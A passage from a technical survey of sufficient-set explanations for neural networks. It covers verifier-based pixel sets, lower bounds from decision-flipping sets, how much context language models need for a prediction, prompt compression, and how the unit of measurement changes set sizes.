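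The sets were much larger for misclassified digits, at 399 pixels for the ordinary network. This agrees with what Kelly and colleagues found on ImageNet but disagrees with Carter and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. It also fits the linear formula, since a network probably has a smaller margin on an image it gets wrong, which leaves fewer pixels free. Wu, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict whether the network was right, based on the set's size and the network's confidence. The classifier was 82% accurate on MNIST and 73% accurate on GTSRB.

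The networks in the table are very small. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten units each, and the GTSRB networks distinguish only ten kinds of sign. The largest network with a reported result seems to be one with 106,416 ReLU units, which Wu, Wu and Barrett tested on GTSRB in 2022. Each image took nearly two and a half hours with $\epsilon$ at 3% and a fast verifier that leaves some questions unanswered.

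In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues computed sets for a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10. They describe these as the first worst-case sets for such a complex architecture, though the layer sizes they list add up to only a few thousand units. The exact version of VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. Their method took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, with $\epsilon$ at 2/255, or 0.8%. One round freed fewer than six pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476, leaving a set of about 548. For the full procedure they report only 241 free pixels, or a set of 783, even though its last step can only free more. The two averages may cover different images.

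*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by shrinking the network. It first looks for a sufficient set on a much smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If too many features fail, the method enlarges the small network step by step. In the paper's experiments, this method found much smaller sets than earlier verifier-based methods did, and in less time. Most of the sets that heuristic methods produced for comparison were not sufficient in the worst case.

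### Lower bounds from sets that can flip the decision

All the sizes so far are upper bounds on the size of the smallest sufficient set. To show that no smaller set exists, researchers look for *decision-flipping* sets (called contrastive examples in the literature), which are groups of features that can change the decision when their values change and all other features stay fixed. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every decision-flipping set. Otherwise, all the features in some flipping set could vary, and the decision could change.

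Conversely, any set that overlaps with every decision-flipping set is sufficient. If a set is not sufficient, some change to the features outside it flips the decision, so those features form a decision-flipping set that does not overlap with it. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the smallest set that overlaps with every decision-flipping set.

In the five-bit example, any three bits form a decision-flipping set, because setting them to 0 leaves only two 1s. Two bits are too few for a worst-case sufficient set because they don't overlap with the set formed by the other three. Any three bits overlap with every decision-flipping set, so the smallest worst-case sufficient set has three bits.

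Listing all decision-flipping sets of a real network is impractical, but a few of them already give a lower bound. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use sets of one and two features. If a feature can flip the decision alone, every sufficient set must contain it. Among the remaining features, they look for pairs that can flip the decision together, and every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each pair. The fewest features that achieve this for all pairs form what graph theory calls a minimum vertex cover. The bound is

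$$\text{number of single flipping features} + \text{size of the minimum vertex cover} \le \text{smallest size}.$$

For example, if the deletion procedure returns seven features and the lower bound on the size of the smallest set is five, the returned set is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest.

A 784-pixel image has up to 306,936 pairs to test, but each test is usually fast because all other pixels are fixed. Bassan and Katz found that single features and pairs gave good approximations for networks that classify digits and clothing. They argue that such small flipping sets should be common in large networks too, since attackers can sometimes change a network's decision by altering one pixel.

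The bound is weak when the evidence is spread over many features. In the five-bit example, no single bit or pair can flip the decision, so the bound is zero although the true minimum is three. The bound is probably also weak for images when $\epsilon$ is small, because changing one or two pixels by at most 1% each can hardly affect the output. Bassan and Katz let features take any value in their full range, which makes it much more likely that a small set of them can flip the decision.

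La Malfa and colleagues use decision-flipping sets to find the smallest sufficient set exactly. Their search keeps a list of flipping sets and proposes the smallest set of words that overlaps with all of them. If the verifier proves that this set is sufficient, it must be the smallest, because every sufficient set must overlap with every set on the list. If not, its counterexample gives a new flipping set to add to the list.

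In a three-bit example from Bassan and Katz, either the third bit alone or the first two together guarantee the decision. The search first proposes the empty set, and a counterexample that changes all three bits puts $\{1,2,3\}$ on the list. It may then propose bit 1, which fails when bits 2 and 3 change, and bit 2, which fails when bits 1 and 3 change. Bit 3 is the only single bit in all three listed sets, and it passes. The search tested four sets and proved that no smaller set guarantees the decision, while the deletion procedure could have stopped at bits 1 and 2.

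La Malfa and colleagues found that this search often had trouble finishing on their sentiment analysis networks, especially when the range was large. A counterexample that changes nearly every word gives little information about which words matter, so they added adversarial attacks that change as few words as possible. These attacks produce small flipping sets and shorten the search.

### Networks trained to give short sets

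Instead of searching for a set afterwards, one can train the network to output it. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the network produces its usual prediction and a second output $e(x)$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features above a threshold form the set $S$. During training, the network also processes a masked input $z$ that keeps only the features in $S$ and fills in the rest. The quantity to minimise is roughly

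$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{same}} + \xi \lVert e(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second is large when the predictions on $z$ and $x$ differ, and the third penalizes the total of the numbers in $e(x)$, with weight $\xi$. Without the third term, the network could return all the features, since the full set is always sufficient. Training can fill in $z$ with a fixed baseline, random values or the most damaging values it can find, and this choice determines which definition of sufficiency the network is trained to meet.

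In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) applied this to an LSTM that predicts the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. They filled in the other features at random, so their results concern probabilistic sufficiency. They compared its accuracy with an ordinary LSTM's on four event logs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the best of six values of $\xi$, and the second is for the better of the two lowest values, which push less strongly for a small set.

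| Event log | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, self-explaining | Features in the set | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk tickets | 66.9% | 79.9%, 73.0% | 16.1, 22.6 | 41%, 74% |
| Loan applications | 77.9% | 77.1%, 77.1% | 103.0, 103.0 | 64%, 64% |
| IT incidents | 69.2% | 70.9%, 68.9% | 125.1, 164.1 | 48%, 61% |
| Loan offers | 75.5% | 71.8%, 71.4% | 6.2, 7.7 | 67%, 81% |

The largest loss in accuracy is about four percentage points, on loan offers. The gain of 13 points on the helpdesk log is surprisingly large for a change meant only to add explanations. One possible reason is that Bassan, Gur and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the self-explaining networks but appear to have used a fixed one for the ordinary LSTM.

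These sizes include the position number of every event, which the method always keeps, and the inputs have room for 15, 74, 123 and 5 events respectively. Excluding the position numbers, the network selected an average of about 1, 29, 2 and 1 features per set in the first setting. The sets are then very short for three of the four logs, but many of them fail. On the helpdesk log, only 41% passed a test in which the other features took uniformly random values. Lowering the penalty on size raised this to 74%, but it also raised the number of selected features from about one to nearly eight.

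Anchors did worse on the ordinary LSTM. With ten minutes per prediction, it found a set that passed the same test for only 2% to 16% of predictions. On two logs it ran out of time in most cases. Many of the sets it did find failed the test, perhaps partly because the test drew values from a different distribution than Anchors had used. The self-explaining network produces its set in a few milliseconds, but without proof that the set keeps the decision.

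### Guarantees and unrealistic inputs

Critics object that a worst-case set has to withstand inputs that never occur, such as an image in which every free pixel changes by exactly the amount that hurts the classifier most, or a point in embedding space that lies between words. A set that is needlessly large for this reason may poorly describe how the model handles ordinary inputs. The problem is worse when the free inputs can vary over their full range instead of within a small $\epsilon$, and La Malfa and colleagues expect that most of their texts would then need every word.

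Some features that look unnecessary belong in the set. In an MNIST image of a 2, VeriX keeps dark background pixels as well as the white stroke, because making those pixels white could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. The absence of a line there is part of the evidence for a 2, and a method that selects only the conspicuous parts of the image would miss it.

Supporters reply that only the worst-case definition gives a guarantee. Sampling can easily miss rare failures, as Wu, Wu and Barrett showed by laying other images over the pixels outside 200 anchors. On MNIST, 85% of the anchors kept the decision every time after 10 overlays, but only 37% did after 1,000. On GTSRB, 15% did after 1,000. In one case, an overlay made the network classify a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

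However, the guarantee for VeriX's own sets covers only changes of up to 5% per pixel on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. An overlay changes pixels by far more than that, so the proof does not rule out the same kind of failure. A worst-case set would be safe to rely on if the range contained every realistic input, though the set might be larger than necessary. A small ball around one photograph contains very few of those inputs. For the taxiing aircraft, $\epsilon = 5\%$ covers a slight change in brightness, but not a puddle across the centre line.

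## How much context language models need

A language model's context, the text it receives before it writes anything, can run to thousands of tokens. Researchers have used three methods to measure how much of it the model needs. The first looks for the tokens that keep one next-token prediction, and the second looks for the parts of a prompt that keep one answer. The third shortens prompts and checks whether average accuracy on a benchmark falls. Only the first two look for sufficient sets, because average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

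### The smallest context behind one predicted word

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, so its most basic decision is a single token. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. It looked for the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model still ranks the same next token first. For example, in a news sentence about the US Supreme Court rejecting a case against the death penalty, the model needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

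Their search runs in the opposite direction to backward selection. It starts with only the last token before the prediction, which has to stay because a transformer produces the next token from that position. It then tries each of the other tokens, adds the one that most raises the probability of the original prediction, and repeats until that prediction ranks first. Tokens outside the set are left out, with no filler in their place.

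The search takes little compute when the set is small, because each run of the model covers only a few tokens. Finding $m$ tokens in a context of $t$ takes on the order of $m^3 t$ operations, and one ordinary run on the whole context takes on the order of $t^2$. For a context of 1,000 tokens, the two are about equal at ten tokens. In practice, the search took 0.30 seconds per prediction, while trying all sets in order of size took more than a minute. The set it finds may not be irreducible, since the search never checks whether a token it added early is still necessary.

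The worry about unnatural inputs also applies to text with missing words. If GPT-2 receives only the word "the", in any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on full text half of the time and on random subsets of the tokens, of random size, the other half. This took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text.

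They tested the search on 175 template prompts and 107 story passages. A typical prompt is "When my flight landed in Japan, ... I was staying in the capital,", where the ellipsis stands for an irrelevant remark about a dream and the next word is "Tokyo". The passages come from Lambada, a collection in which people can reliably guess the last word only if they know the wider story. The table gives the average number of tokens in the set. The other methods add tokens in an order based on the model's gradients or attention weights.

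| Text | Greedy search | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 7.1 | 14.5 | 38.0 |
| Templates, without fine-tuning | 13.1 | 19.5 | 41.1 |
| Story passages | 17.9 | 48.7 | 73.9 |

The greedy sets for the templates always contained the word that determines the answer, such as "Japan". But 57% of them also contained at least one token from the irrelevant remark, which suggests that some were larger than necessary. For 40 of the templates, Vafa and colleagues also found the smallest sufficient set by exhaustive search, and the greedy sets were 1.2 times as large on average. Such direct checks of a greedy search on a deep network are rare, but this one covers only easy cases, because the exhaustive search could finish only where six tokens or fewer were enough. Greedy sets may exceed the minimum by more in harder cases.

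Fine-tuning nearly halved the size of the sets, from 13.1 tokens to 7.1, whereas the fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues made reduced texts longer. This is probably because Feng and colleagues trained their models to be less certain about fragments, while Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to predict the right word from them.

On the story passages, the worst method needed 73.9 tokens on average, so the passages must average at least that length, and 17.9 tokens are at most about a quarter of the text. People needed less, at 6.0 words on average. One volunteer ranked the words of each passage by how informative they were, and another saw them one at a time in that order and tried to guess the passage's last word. Some of the gap between people and GPT-2 arises because GPT-2's tokens are often parts of words.

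### How far back a prediction reaches

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, worked with newer models and much longer texts, but considered only unbroken runs of recent tokens. Let $s$ be the text so far, $t$ the token that actually comes next in the document, and $s_{[-\ell:]}$ the last $\ell$ tokens of $s$. The minimal context length is

$$\text{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\{\ell : \text{top}(s_{[-\ell:]}) = t \ \text{ and } \ p_1(s_{[-\ell:]}) - p_2(s_{[-\ell:]}) \ge 0.2\},$$

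where $\text{top}$ is the token the model ranks first, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of its two highest-ranked tokens. The model therefore has to predict the next token correctly, with a lead of at least 20 percentage points. In one of their examples, a medium window gives "friend", which makes sense but is not the word in the text, and only a longer window gives the correct "neighbour".

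They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B) on six datasets. Three datasets contain shorter texts (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles), cut to the first 1,000 tokens. The other three contain government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens each. They took 100 documents from each dataset and 100 positions from each document. At each position, they started with the last 32 tokens and widened the window until the model met both conditions. They hid the earlier text by blocking the model's attention to it, so the visible tokens kept their original positions.

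For 75–80% of sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from the long documents, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. In a text of 7,000 tokens, 96 tokens is 1.4% of the context. The paper's results section gives a higher range, about 80–90%, for windows of 32 to 96 tokens. In the long documents, the number of predictions that need a window of length $\ell$ falls roughly as $\ell^{-1.5}$ to $\ell^{-2}$, so a window twice as long is about a third to a quarter as common.

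Vakilian and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with smaller Llama models, with required leads of 5 and 10 points, in Wikipedia articles in seven languages besides English, and in medical, mathematical and programming texts. Whole words and word fragments gave nearly the same curves, which suggests that the easy cases are not mostly the ends of words that the tokenizer has split. Adjectives and adverbs needed distant text slightly more often than nouns and verbs.

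Some independent support comes from 2024 work by Nguyen, cited by Vakilian and colleagues, in which simple rules based on short runs of tokens matched 68–79% of transformers' top predictions.

### What a window of recent tokens leaves out

The 75–80% figure covers only predictions that the model gets right, with a clear lead, when it has the whole text. It excludes words that are hard to predict, which may well need more context. This fits the analysis of anchors, where less confident classifications needed longer anchors.

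The window sizes are also coarse. The smallest is 32 tokens, so a prediction that needs only two tokens counts the same as one that needs 30. For the long documents, the sizes grow in steps of 64, so 96 is only the second size that Vakilian and colleagues tried.

The shortest run of recent tokens that suffices gives only an upper bound on the size of a smallest sufficient set, and sometimes a very loose one. In the template about the flight to Japan, a window has to reach back about 30 words to include "Japan", although a handful of scattered tokens would be enough. If a government report names an agency once, 5,000 tokens before the prediction, the minimal context length is over 5,000 even if the model needs only the name and a few nearby words. The long tail of the measurements therefore shows how far back the evidence can be, but doesn't show how many tokens it takes up.

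An average over tokens can also hide the ones that matter to a reader. If each token of a ten-token answer independently had a 75% chance of needing only 96 tokens of context, that much context would be enough for all ten only about 6% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but even when nearby text is enough to predict most of the words in a sentence, predicting the one name it contains can require a distant passage.

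Vakilian and colleagues suspect that this imbalance makes models favour words that fit the recent text. They wrote a procedure that detects when the full context changes the prediction and raises the probability of the tokens that the full context makes more likely. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the procedure raised Qwen2-7B's score for overlap with the correct answer from 59.4 to 63.2. On questions about long stories, it raised LLaMA-3-8B's score from 24.0 to 32.0.

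### Keeping the whole distribution

A text often has several reasonable next words, and a model that samples its output can choose any of them. Vakilian and colleagues therefore also measured how much recent text keeps the model's probabilities for the next token close to those it computes from the full context. This version doesn't require knowledge of the true next token. The distance they use is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

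$$d(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + q),$$

where $\text{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They tried limits of 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the favourite has a probability of 90% with the full text. If a short window lowers that to 70%, the distance is about 0.18 with natural logarithms, which passes the looser limit but fails the stricter one. The first definition would accept the window without difficulty, because the favourite still leads by 40 points.

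Far fewer predictions pass this test with a short window, as the figures for LLaMA-3-8B show.

| Dataset | Window | Keeps the correct token | Keeps the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens or fewer | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News | 64 tokens or fewer | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens or fewer | 78.2% | 31.7% |

With the limit at 0.2, short windows are still the most common result. At 0.1, the curve flattens and even becomes U-shaped, because many predictions need either very little of the text or nearly all of it. Those that need nearly all of it come mainly from short sequences, especially those with up to 200 tokens. The models rarely need all of the text in the long documents.

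The result also depends on how the model picks its output. If it always takes the top token, the distribution puts all its weight on that token, so the distance is either zero or at its maximum, and the choice between the two limits doesn't matter. The flattening appears with methods that sample from several likely tokens. For the same text and model, the last 96 tokens can therefore be enough to preserve the most likely word but far too few to preserve the probabilities of the alternatives.

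### Which sentences keep an answer

Users care more about whole answers than about single tokens. For an answer based on documents, the natural features are sentences or passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for finding the sentences in the context that led a model to make a particular statement:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the context, each with probability one half.
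2. Run the model on what is left and record the probability $p$ of the original statement, without letting the model write a new one.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sentences were present, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the sentences' scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a sentence in the context relevant to a statement the model generates if deleting that sentence alone changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Across a set of news summaries and a set of factual questions, statements usually had few relevant sentences, even in long contexts. In one example, LLaMA-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of these sentences accounted for most of the probability of a statement in the answer, and their effects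 were roughly additive.

The number of relevant sentences can be smaller or larger than the size of a sufficient set. If an article gives a date twice, deleting either sentence alone changes little, so neither counts as relevant, although the model needs one of them. A sentence can also count as relevant when the model doesn't need it to keep its decision, because deleting it could lower a statement's probability from 0.9 to 0.45 and still leave that statement the likeliest answer.

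The fitted weights could still help find sufficient sets. If the linear model were exact, one could restore sentences in order of weight, highest first, until the statement's probability reached a chosen threshold. This would give a smallest sufficient set, because Carter and colleagues proved that greedy selection is optimal for weighted sums. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the weights for other purposes, such as having LLaMA-3-8B answer again from only the highest-weighted sentences. On HotpotQA, the model gave better answers on average with the top two to 16 sentences than with the full context. This is good evidence that a few sentences contain what the model needs to answer well. But the improvement also means that some answers changed, so the selected sentences did not always keep the original decision.

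### Evidence for the model and evidence for the answer

More recent work on retrieval, where a system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, also uses the term "sufficient" evidence, but usually in a different sense. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) calls a set of passages sufficient for a question if it contains the information needed to derive a complete answer, regardless of which model reads it.

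Context that is sufficient for a model to keep its decision may not support the answer. If someone asks for the capital of Japan and the system retrieves ten passages, a model that already knows the answer will say "Tokyo" with or without them. The empty set is then sufficient for its decision, although only a passage that names the capital supports the answer. A model can also misread a passage and base a false statement on it. That passage may be sufficient for the model's decision even though it doesn't support the statement.

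A model's behaviour is a poor test of whether the evidence is complete. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* compares sufficient and insufficient sets of passages on questions about invented news, which no model could know from training. Four methods scored each set using an answer the model generated from it. They ranked the sufficient set higher only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

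Other studies also define sufficiency by what the text supports. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) assembles sets of memories for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. A language model judges whether each set as a whole supports the answer, because a set of relevant memories may still lack a necessary fact. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) looks for passages that support or contradict each claim in an answer. Its sets should be small enough for a person to check but include at least one passage that supports the claim, if the system retrieved one. The size of such a set may reflect the documents much more than how much of them the model used.

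### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four language models on three multiple-choice datasets with the questions removed, leaving only the options. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, the model did better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test questions alone did not seem to explain this, and neither did a preference for certain options regardless of the others. The models could sometimes guess a relevant question from the options, and occasionally the original one.

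This resembles the finding that models for SNLI can often do without the premise, but accuracy gives only partial information about individual decisions. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right with the full prompt and 50% right with the options alone. It must give the same correct answer both ways on at least 30% of the questions, and for those the options are a sufficient set. Some of these matches will be luck, because a random guess matches the original answer a quarter of the time with four options, and more often with fewer.

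A model that can answer correctly from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) makes this point and tests it on a set of items where a model that ignored the question would do badly. Models that relied on the options much more than others should have dropped sharply in rank on this set, but none dropped enough for the paper to call it a "choices-only cheater". An input can have several sufficient sets, so finding that the options are one of them doesn't show that the model relied on them when it had the whole input.

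Both studies date from 2024, and their accuracy figures should not be carried over to the much stronger models of today.

### Shortening prompts

Prompt compression shortens prompts so that they cost less and run faster. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026) defines the task as finding the shortest prompt that keeps the quality of the model's output about the same. One popular tool, LLMLingua, uses a small language model to find and delete tokens that carry little information. Its successor, LLMLingua-2, uses a classifier with 355 million parameters to decide which tokens to keep.

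Keeping average quality stable is a much weaker requirement than keeping every answer the same. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after compression, as many as 30 answers may have gone from right to wrong and another 30 from wrong to right. *CompactPrompt* (2025) reports that compression raised accuracy on questions about financial tables and text by up to six points for Claude 3.5 and five for GPT-4.1 Mini. A gain of five points means at least one answer in 20 changed. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell under most settings. The method also abbreviates phrases, so the shortened prompt is not just a subset of the original.

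*GACC-Bench* (2026) tests stronger compression by checking whether the compressed text serves a given goal and several questions related to it. When a language model had compressed the text for the goal, leaving about 5% of it, the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 27.0% of the individual questions correctly and scored 4.8% on covering whole goals. With text compressed by the best of the LLMLingua tools, it scored 11.5% on individual questions and zero on whole goals.

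Despite these low scores, the model may need no more than 5% of the text to answer each question. If ten questions each depend on a different 1%, a shortened text must keep 10% to answer them all. The tools may also have kept the wrong 5%, just as a greedy search can miss the smallest sufficient set.

*Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter prompts, but its method lets a language model rewrite the text and accepts outputs with a similar meaning. The 60 original prompts were machine-written and averaged 128 words. The table gives the length of the shortened prompt as a share of the original for three search methods.

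| Search | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| One rewriting step, which can be repeated | 8% | 17% |
| Many competing rewrites over several rounds | 4% | 19% |
| A model trained to compress | 22% | 25% |

At 4% of its original length, a 128-word prompt is about five words long. The outputs had an average BERTScore similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 to the originals. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal vectors, and it tends to be high for any two fluent English texts on related subjects, so the outputs may still differ greatly from the originals in content. The search could also trade similarity for brevity, because its objective weights the two equally. Shortening a prompt from 10% of its original length to 4% makes up for a 0.06 loss in similarity. Regardless of similarity, a rewritten prompt isn't a sufficient set, because one new word can replace a whole phrase.

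The smaller model needed less of the prompt here, whereas Alfageeh and colleagues found that larger models generally needed less. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of model size, because one study tested two models and the other six, and they defined "the same output" differently. Alfageeh and colleagues describe size as the dominant factor in one place but as less important than the model's family in another.

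### Evidence on the strongest models

All the set sizes for single predictions and answers in this section, and in the earlier ones on text, come from models with at most 72 billion parameters that researchers could run themselves. None comes from the strongest closed models of 2026. The figures for Claude 3.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are average accuracies, which don't show how much of an input is enough to keep a single decision. For now, any claim about whether the strongest models' decisions have small sufficient sets is mostly extrapolation.

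One obstacle is that the companies that run closed models usually let outsiders only send and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Researchers can then delete parts of a prompt and run the model again, as Alfageeh and colleagues did, but they cannot compute gradients or hide tokens while the others keep their positions. They could still measure a minimal context length by cutting off the start of the text, but would need the two highest probabilities to check the 20-point lead. The version based on distributions would need many more probabilities, or many samples.

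Some recent methods work with text alone. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a substitute model on prompts and a closed model's responses, then uses the substitute to pick out the prompt sentences that drive a chosen part of a response. Showing that these sentences are sufficient would still require running the original model on them alone.

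The number of runs is a second obstacle. A full sweep of backward selection over a 5,000-token prompt takes about 12.5 million runs. If the search removes whole sentences instead, a prompt with 200 sentences takes 20,100 runs. That is feasible for a few prompts on a commercial service but expensive for thousands.

### When outputs vary

Even with unlimited runs, it is unclear what counts as keeping the same answer when a model's answers are sampled. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on the full prompt. Two runs on that prompt then agree only 58% of the time, so a test that compares single outputs would often report a changed answer even though the prompt is the same. Because outputs can differ by chance in this way, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, 2025) measures a model's sensitivity to each token by comparing distributions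 of outputs.

An insufficient set can also pass by chance, so Alfageeh and colleagues check a prompt again after it passes. If it fails the second check, they label it "flaky" and don't count it as a success. Some insufficient prompts still get through. A shortened prompt that produces the original answer only 20% of the time has a 4% chance of passing both checks, so a search that tries hundreds of such prompts will accept several of them.

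A better definition would require the original answer to have at least a stated probability, or the distribution of answers to stay within some distance of the original distribution. This resembles probabilistic sufficiency, except that the randomness comes from the model's sampling instead of the values that fill in for missing features. Estimating a probability near 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 runs, so doing this for every step of the 200-sentence sweep would take more than six million runs.

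When a model's output is free text, researchers must also decide which differences between outputs matter. Essays can make the same argument in different words, while changing a single character can break a program. Researchers have compared exact formulas, final answers, similarity scores and the verdicts of other language models. A looser comparison either shrinks the smallest sufficient set or leaves it the same size.

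Long reasoning makes it harder to choose whether to keep a model's reasoning fixed when removing parts of its prompt. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and these become part of the context for everything that follows. If the reasoning is kept fixed, the answer may stay the same after almost any removal, because the reasoning already contains it. If the model reasons again from the shortened prompt, each run takes a lot of compute and may reach the same answer through different reasoning.

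The available evidence concerns single tokens. In a small test, Vakilian and colleagues measured minimal context lengths in text written by S1, a reasoning model, and found that they skewed slightly more toward short contexts than in ordinary documents. However, Qwen2.5-7B, not S1, made the predictions. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning may follow from the previous line even if the final answer depends on a condition in the problem statement that the model used only once.

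An agent that searches the web or runs a program receives new text after each action, so removing one sentence from its instructions can change its first search, the results and the context for every later action. "The same decision" could mean the same first action, the same sequence of actions or the same final outcome. If an agent run again on the same instructions has an independent 95% chance of repeating each of 20 actions, it repeats the whole sequence only 36% of the time.

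To get around this, researchers could record a complete run and treat each action as a separate decision, with the context the agent had at that moment as the input. They could then delete parts of that context and check whether the agent still takes the same next action. This would measure the sufficient sets of single steps with existing methods. It would not show which parts of the original instructions are enough for the whole task, because a small change that is harmless at one step can lead to different actions later in the run.

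## How the choice of unit changes the count

Earlier measurements counted words, tokens, sentences or pixels. Changing the unit can change the size of a sufficient set by a factor of hundreds even though the model needs the same content, so a figure such as "ten features" means little unless the unit is stated.

### One photograph and one report

Suppose a classifier takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and a square of 40 by 40 pixels around a dog's muzzle is enough for it to answer "dog". The square has 1,600 features if each pixel counts as one. A 7 by 7 grid divides the photograph into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the square overlaps between four and nine of them, depending on its position. A program that splits the picture along visible edges might put the muzzle and the rest of the head in a single segment of 6,000 pixels.

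Now suppose a language model answers a question about a 5,000-token report and needs only a two-token name and a four-token date from it. Each sentence has 25 tokens, each passage has ten sentences, and the name and date are in different passages. The table assumes that the extra material in the larger units doesn't change either decision.

| Unit | Features in the input | Features in the set | Share of the input kept |
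|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 50,176 | 1,600 | 3.2% |
| Patch | 49 | 4 to 9 | 8% to 18% |
| Segment | 20 | 1 | 12% |
| Token | 5,000 | 6 | 0.12% |
| Sentence | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Passage | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Coarser units give smaller counts, but the set then includes more material that the model doesn't need, especially when the necessary features are scattered. If a classifier needed 49 pixels, one in each patch, the set would be 0.1% of the image when measured in pixels and the whole image when measured in patches. The gradient search of Carter and colleagues can return such scattered sets.

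Any sufficient set of patches is also a sufficient set of pixels, so a result of four patches of 1,024 pixels each proves that 4,096 pixels are enough, though the smallest sufficient pixel set may be far smaller. Expanding a sufficient pixel set to whole patches keeps it sufficient under worst-case sufficiency, but with a fixed fill such as grey, the added pixels may change the decision. Suppose one pixel is enough for "dog", but another pixel in the same patch cancels its effect unless a third pixel, in a different patch, is also visible. The smallest sufficient set is then one pixel if we count in pixels, but two patches if we count in patches.

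### Counting patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for sufficient sets of patches on VGGNet, an older convolutional network. A set was sufficient if the network kept at least 90% of its confidence in its original class when the other patches were set to zero. Their beam search used a heat map of the image as a guide, added one patch at a time and kept up to 15 promising combinations.

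For 80% of the images, the search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer. Ten patches is a fifth of the picture, or 10,240 pixels at this resolution. Restoring ten patches in the order given by either of two standard heat maps was enough for only about half of the images, so the search method affects the result here too.

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied the same kind of search to 13 networks and 5,000 images, filling the hidden patches with a blurred copy of the image. Coarse patches speed up the search and, according to the paper, also make it less likely to find a pattern of pixels that fools the network. They also removed patches from each sufficient set and counted how many of the smaller sets still kept at least half of the original confidence. The table gives the range of averages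 for each type of network. "Distilled" transformers learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

| Type of network | Sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional (2) | 6.8 to 6.9 | 7.2 to 7.3 | 297 to 330 |
| Newer convolutional (3) | 9.5 to 11.0 | 5.9 to 6.4 | 332 to 592 |
| ConvNeXt (1) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Transformers (4) | 7.2 to 9.0 | 7.5 to 8.8 | 2,408 to 7,268 |
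| Distilled transformers (3) | 10.1 to 12.6 | 5.5 to 5.9 | 254 to 468 |

The sets cover 11% to 18% of the image on average, within the range of about 1% to 25% from the pixel searches. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt combine evidence from many parts of the image, so their confidence falls gradually as patches disappear. The other networks need fewer patches but lose confidence quickly without them. If this is right, the size of a transformer's sufficient set should depend heavily on the threshold, since many smaller sets that fail at 90% would pass at 50%.

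The gradual loss of confidence seems to come mainly from how a network rescales its internal signals. When Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in a version of ConvNeXt, the number of smaller sets fell from 3,090 to 673, but the average size of the sufficient sets only changed from 6.6 patches to 6.5. Two networks can therefore have equally small sufficient sets but respond very differently when part of a set is removed.

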